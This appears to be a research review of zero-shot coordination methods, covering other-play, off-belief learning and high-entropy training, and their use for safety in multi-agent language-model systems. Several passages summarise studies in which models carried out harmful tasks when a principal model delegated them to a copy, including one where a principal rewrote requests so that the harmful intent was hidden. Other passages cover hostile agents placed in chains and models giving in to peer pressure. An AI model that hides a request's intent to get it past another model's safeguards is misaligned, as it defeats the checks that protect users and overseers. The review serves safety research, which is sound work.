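# Zero-Shot Coordination Methods in Language-Model Multi-Agent Safety Training

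## Zero-shot coordination and the safety problem it might help with

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training an artificial agent to cooperate well with partners it never met in training. The name comes from cooperative reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* because agents that practise only with themselves tend to develop private habits that fail with anyone else. They had in mind cases such as self-driving cars from competing firms that meet on the same road. Language models from different companies now often meet in a similar way, for instance when coding tools such as Cursor put them to work on the same program.

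AI safety researchers have a narrower worry about how language models respond to requests from other models. Developers train models in safety behaviour, which means refusing harmful requests, staying within the authorised task and still helping with legitimate requests. Most of this training and testing has one model answering one user, so how a model behaves when the request comes from another model is much less clear. Zero-shot coordination methods are worth considering here because they were built for unfamiliar partners.

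### How an agent learns with a partner

A reinforcement learner has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen so far. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. When two agents learn this way and always receive the same reward as each other, they are playing a common-payoff game.

The formal model of such a game is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Each agent has its own set of actions and its own observations, which may reveal only part of the world's state. A transition rule determines how the agents' joint actions change the state, and all agents receive the same reward. The score of a pair of policies, J(π¹, π²), is the expected total reward when π¹ takes the first role and π² the second.

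Cat & Dog is one of the smallest games that shows how zero-shot coordination can fail. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses it to test language models. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or take 1 point and end the game. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or take half a point and end the game.

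Suppose one learner controls both roles and starts from random play. By chance, Alice's policy turns the light on slightly more often for cats. Bob then scores slightly higher by guessing "cat" than "dog" when the light is on, so his policy shifts toward "cat", which in turn makes turning the light on for cats score higher for Alice. The two shifts reinforce each other until light means cat and the pair scores 10 every time. If Alice's policy had happened to favor dogs at the start, light would mean dog and the pair would score just as well. A shared way of signalling like this, which works only because both sides use it, is called a convention.

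For a language model the loop is the same but the pieces are bigger. The observation is the text in front of the model: its instructions and the messages so far. The action is the whole next message. The model writes that message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a message m with tokens w₁ to wₙ, given the history h, is a product:

π(m | h) = p(w₁ | h) × p(w₂ | h, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | h, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

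The trainer scores the outcome once the conversation ends. If the score is better than typical, the trainer changes the model's parameters to raise log π(m | h), the log-probability of the whole message. If the score is worse, the trainer lowers it. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) applies this kind of joint training to safety. It trains a conversation model together with a second model that gives it feedback, and rewards both based on one shared outcome.

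### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means testing it with partners that learned independently of it. Take two separate training runs of Cat & Dog, and say that run A settled on "light means cat" and run B on "light means dog". Their scores are:

| | Bob from run A | Bob from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice from run A | 10 | −10 |
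| Alice from run B | −10 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other two cells hold the cross-play scores. Since an agent may do better in one role than in the other, Hayler and colleagues average over both seatings:

J(i, j) = ½ [J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²) + J(πⱼ¹, πᵢ²)]

Here that comes to −10. A developer who looks only at self-play sees two flawless agents.

A more careful Alice would consider the probability p that Bob, a stranger, shares her convention. If he always guesses, using the light is worth 20p − 10 points to her on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. The light is better only when p is above 0.75, and its expected value is zero if Bob is equally likely to hold either convention. Self-play never rewards this caution because p is always 1 there.

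Hu and colleagues measured an equally wide gap in Hanabi, a much richer cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. They trained twelve agents with an algorithm called SAD, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with the partner from their own run and 2.52 with agents from the other runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

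Language models learn conventions from text, so they can be tested on a game without being trained on it first. Hayler and colleagues count two copies of one model as self-play and two different models as cross-play. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to signal a cat, and so coordinated well with its own copy. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog. Each model's written reasoning justified its own choice as the natural one, and cross-play scores were well below the 5 points available for removing the wall. Describing the partner also changed play. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When the prompt added that the partner was an identical copy, the figure fell to about 5%, and the model switched on the light whichever animal was present, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

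However, language models may not fail with unfamiliar partners in the way the Hanabi agents did. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that mixed one Grok 3 Mini player with o4-mini players scored between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3. The paper calls this result preliminary, and it covers only one pairing of models. The scores are also far below SAD's 24, so these models may have had few private conventions to lose.

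### A learning rule that strangers could share

Hu and colleagues imagine independent developers whose agents will one day have to interact, and ask "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" A learning rule is a procedure that takes in a game and returns a policy. Self-play is one such rule, but the Hanabi scores show that it works badly for this purpose. The developers may agree on a rule in advance, but they may not share policies, and the rule may not refer to any particular game. Otherwise they could solve the problem by writing down "light means cat." After training, the agents meet with no chance to talk beforehand and no time to learn. "Zero-shot" therefore allows agreement on general principles but not on how to play the game at hand.

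In Cat & Dog, a good rule leads both developers' agents to the wall. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two strangers who must pull the same one of ten levers. The sensible choice is the lever that stands out, even though it gives a slightly smaller reward.

This set-up assumes that the partner's developer had the same problem in mind and used a compatible rule. Ad hoc teamwork, an older line of research, assumes less. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes it as building an agent that can cooperate with teammates it has never coordinated with and whose policies it cannot change. The teammate could be a person, a hand-written program or another learner, so in much of the work the agent watches its teammates, infers what type they are and adjusts. Hu and colleagues distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination by its arbitrary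 partners and its learning during the interaction. The survey instead treats zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards.

Most meetings between language models look more like ad hoc teamwork than zero-shot coordination, because a model from another company comes from a process that wasn't designed with your model in mind. Some methods called zero-shot coordination have also moved toward ad hoc teamwork. Fictitious co-play, for example, trains an agent with a pool of frozen partners, whose parameters stay fixed while the agent learns. Ad hoc teamwork still assumes a common objective, though teammates may have other goals that do not conflict with the shared task.

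### What changes when the request comes from a model

Safe behavior can itself be a convention among agents trained together. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), racing agents from the same training run almost never collided with each other because they had settled into complementary lines on the track. They were brittle with unfamiliar agents, which the paper attributes to overfitting to their training partners.

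For language models, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, ran a direct comparison. They wrote 49 hazardous tasks, such as building a port scanner for a later attack, and gave each one to six models directly. Then they gave the same tasks to a model in the role of principal, which could refuse or pass an instruction down to a subordinate, a second copy of the same model. The subordinate saw only that instruction. A judge model, GPT-4o, decided whether the harmful task had ended up done in full. The published percentages correspond to these counts out of 49:

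| Model | Alone | Through a subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 38 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7 | 31 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2 |

Three models got clearly worse, one got clearly better, and a difference of two tasks either way means little. The comparison is not quite clean because the principal's prompt pressured it to deliver, while the single model was under no such pressure. Without that pressure, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 38 tasks to 23, still above its 15 alone, while GPT-5 stayed about the same.

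There is another reason to re-examine the GPT-5 result. The principal passed on the harmful intent intact in only one task and rewrote the request to remove it in 34. The judge still counted 18 tasks as fully done, because it scored the output against the original purpose, which the subordinate never saw. A subordinate that writes a port scanner when the request doesn't mention an attack may still have its safety behaviour and only lack the information that would have triggered a refusal. Training a model to treat unfamiliar partners differently would do little to supply that information.

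Both agents in each pair were also copies of one model, so the study shows safety behaviour changing with role and structure even in self-play, where the partner is as familiar as possible. Evidence about unfamiliar senders is thinner. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve open-weight models questions along with a unanimous wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, and 6.9% of the time when the peers were labelled as another model family. Labelling them as the model's own family raised the figure to 16.4%, which was not a statistically significant change, and step-by-step reasoning removed most of the identity effects. The experiment shows that the sender's identity can matter separately from the message's content, but going along with a wrong quiz answer is different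 from going along with a harmful request.

Other studies differ on how general the damage is. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that putting safety-trained models into multi-agent frameworks for operating a computer consistently raised the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's harmful goal. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) found mixed results with GPT-4o. A centrally managed team completed 83.7% of the harmful tasks in one coding benchmark, compared with 62.5% for a single agent. On a benchmark of explicitly harmful requests, the same team completed 29%, compared with 57.3% for the single agent.

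So a model's results when tested alone, good or bad, are a poor guide to its results in a team. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this, since *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe on every input but together form an unsafe system.

### Two goals side by side

Write π for the agent's policy and ρ for a partner's. Coordination research and safety then ask for different things:

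- Coordination: choose π to maximise the average of J(π, ρ) over partners ρ drawn from some distribution P.
- Safety: choose π so that H(π, ρ) ≤ ε for every partner ρ in some set R.

H is the probability of a harmful result, and ε is the highest probability the developer will accept. One policy might earn the full score of 1 with 99 out of 100 partners, but leak a customer's records and earn 0 with the last one, for an average of 0.99. Another might earn 0.9 with all 100 and never leak. The first policy does better on the coordination goal but fails the safety goal. Its average also depends on the leak-triggering partner staying rare, and an attacker who finds that partner can send it every time.

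An agent could satisfy the safety condition, taken literally, by refusing everything. Safe behaviour includes helping with legitimate requests, so a second condition is needed to limit over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. All 49 of Ying and colleagues' tasks were harmful, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's low count doesn't show how often it would refuse a legitimate instruction from another agent.

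*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective that can be adjusted gradually between the two goals by changing the degree of risk aversion. Near zero, the agent plans for the partner behaviour it expects. As risk aversion increases, the agent plans for worse departures from that behaviour, and in the limit it plans for the worst case.

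### How language models differ from the games

The first difference is that a language model's action can be any message, while an agent in two-player Hanabi has only twenty possible actions: five colour hints, five rank hints, five cards to discard and five to play. Other-play, proposed by Hu and colleagues, needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings of states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged.

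Some partners are also hostile, which a common-payoff game excludes by definition. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) reports a test of a chain of safety-trained agents on 159 harmful prompts. The attack success rate rose from 17.61% with every agent intact to 42.77% when an unaligned copy replaced the agent responsible for solving the task. The copy is a mild stand-in for an attacker because it kept the ordinary prompt for its role and had no instructions to subvert the other agents.

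Finally, the trainer cannot change most of the partners. They are pretrained models that belong to other organisations, and their developers have not agreed on a common learning rule. Even joint training inside one laboratory tends to produce a model specialised to its training partner. For example, the feedback model in *The Alignment Waltz* learns to work with one conversation model, and the paper leaves a feedback model that works with any partner to future research.

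## Other-play and off-belief learning: avoiding arbitrary conventions

Self-play agents fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners because each training run forms its own arbitrary conventions, such as what a light means. Other-play and off-belief learning try to prevent such conventions from forming. Other-play shuffles the labels that a convention would rely on. Off-belief learning trains agents to draw no conclusions from their partners' choices, or only conclusions that agents from every other training run would also draw.

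### Relabelling a game

"Light means cat" and "light means dog" work equally well because the rules of Cat & Dog treat the two animals alike. A symmetry makes this idea exact. It is a set of one-to-one maps φ on the states, actions and observations of a game that satisfies three conditions, for all states s and s′, actions a, observations o and agents i:

- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), so the game moves between states with the same probabilities
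- R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s), so the rewards stay the same
- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a), i) = O(o | s, a, i), so each agent sees the same things, relabelled

Φ denotes the set of all symmetries of a game. In Cat & Dog, one symmetry swaps "cat" and "dog" in what Alice sees, what Bob sees when the wall is down, and what Bob can guess, but leaves the light unchanged. In Hanabi, each of the 120 permutations of the five colours is a symmetry. Permuting the ranks is not, because players must build each colour up from 1 to 5.

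A symmetry φ also turns a policy π into another policy φ(π), defined by φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ), where τ is the history an agent has seen. Applying the cat–dog exchange to a Bob who guesses "cat" when the light is on gives a Bob who guesses "dog" instead.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π¹, π²). Hu and colleagues changed one thing, which was to give the agent a randomly relabelled copy of its usual partner:

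π* = argmax over π of E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ

In Cat & Dog, a pair that relies on the light scores 10 on half of the draws and −10 on the other half, so its other-play score is 0. A pair that removes the wall scores 5 on every draw, so other-play selects that policy.

Other-play requires only a small change to the training loop. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws a separate random relabelling of the game for each agent, and the agent sees and acts in its own relabelled version throughout the episode. A Hanabi card that one agent sees as red may appear blue to its partner, and green in the next episode. If an agent starts hinting "red" to mean "play your first card", its partner can't learn the convention because the colour it sees varies between episodes. The hint's literal content survives because the relabelled hint still points at the same physical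 cards.

### The lever game

In the ten-lever game, the two strangers earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels, so each player can only pick at random, and the expected reward is 0.1.

If the payoff of one lever is lowered to 0.9, the other nine still look alike, so two players who choose among them at random match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so both players can find it and earn 0.9 every time. If each player pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and otherwise picks among the nine at random, the expected reward is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9. This is about 0.25 at q = ½ and highest at q = 1.

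Self-play never finds this answer. One learner controls both players, so it earns a full point by having both pull the same one of the nine levers, and switching to the odd lever would lower its score by 0.1. Hu and colleagues trained both methods from 30 random starting points. The self-play agents earned 1 point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs, while the other-play agents earned 0.9 in both settings. Training an agent as the best response to a collection of self-play agents doesn't help either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) observe in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such an agent would spread its picks evenly over the nine levers.

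### Why developers might agree on other-play

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best learning rule that independent developers could share. Their proof starts from the fact that relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score. They can therefore apply a second random relabelling, φ₁, to both sides of the other-play objective:

E[ J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) ] = E[ J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²))) ] = E[ J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)) ]

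The last step holds because φ₂ followed by φ₁ is a uniform draw from Φ, whatever φ₁ is. So a policy's other-play score equals the average score of two players who each independently relabel that policy at random.

Two developers who share no labels are in the same situation. The game gives a learning rule no basis for choosing "light means cat" over "light means dog", so over many training runs the rule must produce every relabelled version of a policy equally often. Developers who independently use the same rule can expect the other-play score of whichever policy the rule targets. Other-play picks the policy with the highest such score, and neither developer gains by switching to another rule while the other keeps using other-play. Hu and colleagues call this a meta-equilibrium, an equilibrium between learning rules instead of moves.

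The argument for other-play needs four premises. The developers must know the symmetries of the game, because the trainer samples from them. They must share no labels, since two people who both know the words "cat" and "dog" could coordinate by alphabetical order. Language models share many labels, so it is unclear what other-play would relabel in their case. Both players must want the same outcome, which rules out a hostile partner. Finally, the partner must use the same rule. An other-play agent that meets a self-play agent in the lever game scores 0, because it always pulls the odd lever and its partner always pulls one of the other nine. A random pick among those nine would have scored 0.11 on average.

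### Hanabi, with agents and with people

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, the self-play algorithm whose agents had scored 2.52 with unfamiliar partners. They also tested an auxiliary task, in which the network learns to predict whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. For each method, they trained twelve agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

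| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly raised cross-play scores and barely lowered self-play scores. But the auxiliary task, which is not based on a theory of symmetry, raised cross-play scores more on its own than other-play did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary task pushes agents to act on solid information and confident predictions.

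Other-play alone worked almost perfectly for the simplest networks but less well for the larger ones, which learned conventions that relabelling doesn't break. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't break this convention because it is the same for every colour.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of the other-play games and 85% of the self-play games. The usual rules score such games as zero, but these results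 include the points earned before the last life was lost.

The self-play agent in this test had scored reasonably well with agents that differed from it only in random seed, averaging 20.99, but it still did poorly with people. A high score between runs of the same code is weak evidence of how well an agent will play with other kinds of partners, which matters for several results below.

### When other-play has several best answers

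The proof also assumes, though Hu and colleagues did not state it, that only one policy (up to compatible variants) achieves the best other-play score. Treutlein and colleagues made the setting precise to test this assumption. In their label-free coordination game, each developer receives the same game with its labels shuffled at random, trains a whole team on it, and keeps one member. These members then play the original game together. The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning rule that scores highest when every developer uses it.

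The counterexample has two levers and two rounds. Players earn 1 in a round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. The levers have no labels, so both players must pick at random in the first round and score 0 on average. If they match, which happens half the time, both could repeat their lever in the second round, or both could switch to the other one. Each plan guarantees a point in the second round after a match and an average of 0 after a mismatch, so each is worth 0.5 in total. Other-play rates the two plans as equally good. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose a point in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the average total drops to −0.5.

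When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents with other-play on this game, separate runs learned each of the two plans about equally often. They suspect something similar happens in Hanabi, where other-play without the auxiliary task left a gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores. That gap might come from the objective itself and not from imperfect training.

To fix this, Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking function that ranks the best policies in the same way for every developer. In practice, a developer trains up to 32 policies and records the games each one plays. The developer then removes the labels from each record by replacing the first distinct action with 0, the next new one with 1, and so on. Repeating a lever becomes "0, 0" and switching becomes "0, 1". A neural network with fixed random weights turns each rewritten record into a number, and the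 developer picks the policy with the highest average. If all developers use the same network, they choose compatible policies. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free coordination problem, and in their experiments it came close to the theoretical optimum.

They then argue that this success is evidence against their formalisation of the problem. Two developers who agree on the weights of a random network have agreed on an arbitrary convention, only one level up from "light means cat", which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. They also built a game in which the two agents have slightly different roles. Every optimal policy there has one particular agent give way after a mismatch, though the choice of agent seems arbitrary. It would be more sensible for both to pick again at random, but that policy scores lower on the formal objective,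 so no optimal solution would learn it.

Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a different test, in which developers may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not random seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Some tie-breakers look natural, such as preferring the simpler plan of repeating what worked. A central authority could also recommend a tie-breaker to everyone, which may be less objectionable for AI developers who already coordinate on standards than it is in theory.

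### Off-belief learning

Other-play blocks only the conventions that break a symmetry, and it needs a list of the symmetries in advance. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that needs no list. The method starts from the difference between the literal content of a hint and what you infer from your partner's decision to give it. If a Hanabi partner points out your green card, you know that the card is green. You might also infer that it is playable, but only if you both follow the convention of hinting playable cards. The paper calls the literal content grounded information.

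The method takes a starting policy π₀ and computes a new policy π₁ in the following way:

1. Fix π₀, usually a policy that picks every action at random.
2. For each history τⁱ that agent i might see, work out the belief B(τ | τⁱ), the probability of each possible true history τ if everyone had played π₀ so far.
3. For each action a, compute the value Q(a | τⁱ) by drawing a true history from that belief, taking the action, and letting everyone play π₁ from then on.
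4. Choose actions with probabilities π₁(a | τⁱ) proportional to exp(Q(a | τⁱ)/T), where T is a small number called the temperature.

The agent thus assumes that its partners acted at random in the past and will act sensibly in the future. The contradiction is deliberate. A random player takes each action equally often whatever it has seen, so its past actions reveal nothing beyond their literal effects. Because the agent expects its partners to play well later, it can still plan to give them useful information.

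In Cat & Dog, Bob sees the light on and assumes that Alice switched it on at random. Cat and dog are then equally likely and a guess is worth 0 points on average, so he ends the game for half a point. Alice therefore expects 0.5 points from switching on the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the wall, since Bob will then see the animal and guess correctly, so she removes the wall. Hu and colleagues trained ten agents this way, and every pairing scored 5 points. They compared this with cognitive hierarchies, a method in which each level plays the best response to the level below. Its first level ended the game at once, because removing the wall loses 5 points and gains nothing when Bob guesses at random.

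Off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀ and T. The beliefs come from π₀ and don't change as π₁ learns, so there is only one possible policy for the last move of the game. That determines the policy for the move before it, and so on back to the start. Two developers who agree on π₀ and T would compute the same policy without exchanging anything else.

Computing exact beliefs is impossible for a game as large as Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues trained a second network on games played by π₀ to guess the player's hidden cards from the history. At every training step, the algorithm draws a hand from this network, simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply with that hand, and learns from the simulated result.

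The process can repeat with π₁ as the new starting policy. A level 2 agent assumes that its partners' past moves came from the level 1 policy, so it expects them to share useful facts and avoid bad moves. If a partner passes over a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason to avoid it. This brings conventions back, but they develop in the same order in every training run.

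In two-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues paired their agents with three unfamiliar ones. Rank Bot was trained with other-play and communicates through ranks. Color Bot was trained similarly but was rewarded for colour hints early in training. Clone Bot was trained to imitate human games from an online platform.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
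| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents scored only 4.05 with Color Bot, even though it was trained by nearly the same method. A small early nudge toward colour hints was enough to make it almost unusable as a partner. Off-belief agents did much better with Color Bot and Clone Bot. Other-play's high score with Rank Bot is weak evidence that it coordinates well with new partners, since Rank Bot was one of its own five training runs. The level 1 score shows that agents can reach nearly 21 out of 25 with no conventions at all.

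If off-belief learning carried over to language models, a level 1 agent would give no weight to an unfamiliar agent's claim that it has permission, because a random sender would make the claim just as often when it was false. The agent would rely only on other evidence, such as an access log. This would protect it from false claims, but it would also ignore true ones and turn away some legitimate requests. It would also need a belief model over free text, which is far harder to build than one that guesses five cards.

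Off-belief learning reduces to self-play in a single round where players move at the same time, because there are no past moves to reinterpret. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players move in sequence without seeing earlier moves, but they note that the order may change the result, so developers would have to agree on that too. Ordering the moves doesn't always help, as the lever game shows. The second player believes that the first pulled a random lever, so it slightly prefers the nine levers that pay 1 but has no reason to choose one over another. The first player anticipates this and picks among the same nine, and the pair earns 0.11 on average.

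### Learning the symmetries, or doing without them

Finding every symmetry of a game is hard in general. Treutlein and colleagues note that it is equivalent to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same up to renaming their nodes. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, instead look for symmetries in trained policies. Their algorithm trains several self-play pairs, then searches for a relabelling that turns one pair's policy into another's. When it finds a close match, it adds the relabelling to a list, trains new pairs with other-play on that list, and repeats until the new agents score as well with unfamiliar partners as with their training partners.

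Bullard and colleagues tested their algorithm on a game in which a sender must tell a receiver which of five goals it has in mind by choosing one of 17 actions. One action has the smallest penalty, and the other sixteen fall into four groups, with the same penalty for every action in a group. Some goals come up much more often than others, so the natural code uses low-penalty actions for common goals. Agents trained by self-play scored 0.95 with their training partners and 0.24 with strangers. Other-play with the true symmetries scored 0.93 in both cases, and so did the new algorithm, which had to discover them. But when the actions had no penalties, the new algorithm's score with strangers fell to 0.27, below the 0.44 that a receiver gets by always guessing the most common goal. With equally common goals, it fell to 0.20, which is chance. The algorithm can only find structure that the game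 already has. Bullard and colleagues also warn that poor policies can lead it to learn wrong symmetries, so they kept only the best 10% of their policies.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) widens the definition of a symmetry to include any relabelling that leaves a policy's expected score unchanged, even if it alters individual transitions or rewards. The paper reports that agents can learn these symmetries from play alone, and that agents trained with other-play coordinate much better using these symmetries than using the stricter kind. The results depend heavily on which policies the search starts from, and the search covers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations.

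A simpler idea is to make agents act more randomly while they learn. Many training algorithms already do this with an entropy bonus. Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, and the bonus makes each update also push the policy toward higher entropy in the situations the agent has just met. A coefficient α sets the strength of this push, and developers usually keep it small. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that above some threshold for α, training can settle on only one policy. Any relabelling of a settled policy is also a settled policy, so if there is only one, no relabelling can change it. The result fails if the trainer adds the entropy to the reward instead, because the agent can then gain by breaking a symmetry when that leads to later rounds with more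 actions to choose from. After training, the agent always takes its most likely action.

In one three-action game, two players each score 2 if both pick action 1 or both pick action 2, −2 if one picks action 1 and the other picks action 2, and 1 if either picks action 3. Agents trained by self-play settle on action 1 or action 2, and average 0 with partners they didn't train with. Forkel and colleagues found that once α passes a value between 1.0 and 1.2, every run settles on action 3 and scores 1 with any partner.

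The proof covers only idealised training, with exact, infinitely small steps, in small games where the policy stores a separate number for every action in every situation. An earlier version of the paper also claimed the result for ordinary noisy training, but the researchers found a mistake in that part, and the claim is now a conjecture.

Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 greatly improved cross-play, in which agents from different training runs play together. Two-player Hanabi agents trained with independent PPO, a standard algorithm, scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play at α = 0.01. At α = 0.05 they scored 24.48 and 24.45, above the previous cross-play record of 24.30. With four players, the same change raised cross-play from 0.31 to 24.10. So for this algorithm, one badly chosen setting caused much of the failure that specialised methods were built to fix. These are scores between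 runs of the same code, though, and the self-play agent that people struggled with had also done well on that measure.

Too much randomness can also make good play impossible to learn. Forkel and colleagues raised the penalty for removing the wall in Cat & Dog to 8 points, so that the best convention-free pair earns 2. At the necessary α, Bob acts so randomly that he often guesses wrong even after seeing the animal. Alice learns that removing the wall isn't worth losing 8 points, so she ends the game for 1 point. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play.

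### Games with no symmetry left to use

When every option is equivalent, avoiding conventions leaves the agents with nothing to agree on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of this kind, in which two players have seven steps to deliberate before they must pick the same card out of five. Each player sees the cards in a different order and with different colours. Other-play stayed at chance (0.2), as did high-entropy training at every α tested. Self-play agents coordinated perfectly with their training partners but scored at chance with partners they had not trained with.

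Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, gives each agent a map of where its partner's network was attending one step earlier, translated into the agent's view. An extra training signal pulls each agent's attention toward the object its partner will focus on next. The agents gradually settle on one card, much as two people might by following each other's gaze. They scored 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play with agents from other runs. Cross-play fell back to chance when the researchers removed the relabelling, the shared attention map or the extra training signal.

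The comparison is biased toward MATE because the other-play and high-entropy agents received no information about their partner during the game, so no training method could have raised them above chance with a stranger. MATE's advantage was smaller in OvercookedV2, a cooking game where agents can watch each other. With strangers, MATE scored 132 (standard error 3), high-entropy training 125 (14) and other-play 117 (11).

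Other-play's score in that game gives reason for caution about assuming that the symmetries are known. An earlier study had reported a score of 47. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to centring each agent's view on the agent, because with the old view agents had formed conventions around fixed positions in the kitchen, which swapping the ingredients did not affect.

MATE also needs a partner that exposes its network's attention at every step, and during training it needs a detector that picks out the relevant objects. A model accessed through another company's interface normally sends only text, not its attention.

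## Whether language has symmetries to train against

Other-play needs a list of the labels that are interchangeable in a game. The list is short for Hanabi, because the rules give the five colours no meaning beyond being different from each other. But language models play through text, and most words already mean something to both players before the game begins. To use other-play on language models, a trainer would first have to decide which parts of the text are only labels.

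### Four candidates

Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Treutlein and colleagues extend the definition in two ways that matter for language. The relabelling may also swap agents, provided each agent's actions match up with those of the agent that takes its place, and it must preserve the probabilities of the possible starting situations.

Agent names look like the easiest case. Suppose two copies of a coding agent, Agent 1 and Agent 2, have the same tools and the same job. Swapping the agents and their names, including in every message they write, leaves the task unchanged. If Agent 1 can write to the production database and Agent 2 can only read it, the swap fails because Agent 2 has no counterpart to some of Agent 1's actions. The trainer can still shuffle just the names if the system assigns them at random. But many names carry information.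 An agent named "administrator" usually has an administrator's rights, so swapping that name with "guest" turns a common starting situation into a rare one, which is not a symmetry under Treutlein and colleagues' conditions.

The order of items is a symmetry in some cases but not others. If a multiple-choice question lists its answers in random order, the trainer can shuffle them and update the answer letters to match without changing which answer is correct. But position carries meaning in a list of steps, in search results sorted by relevance, and in a conversation where a later instruction overrides an earlier one.

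Paraphrase does not meet the strict definition of a symmetry. "Delete the log" and "remove the log file" mean roughly the same thing, and a trainer could swap them. But to build a symmetry, the trainer would have to sort every possible message into groups with exactly the same meaning and shuffle only within those groups. Nobody has such a grouping, and near-equivalent phrases often differ in meaning when used. For example, "remove the log" could also mean taking it off a list.

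When the game is small, changing the prompt's language is a clearer example of a symmetry than paraphrasing. If Cat & Dog has a fixed set of moves, writing "Katze" for "cat" is only a renaming. Treutlein and colleagues would call the English and German versions isomorphic, meaning they are the same game under different labels. With free text, translation has the same problem as paraphrase, since one English sentence has many German translations.

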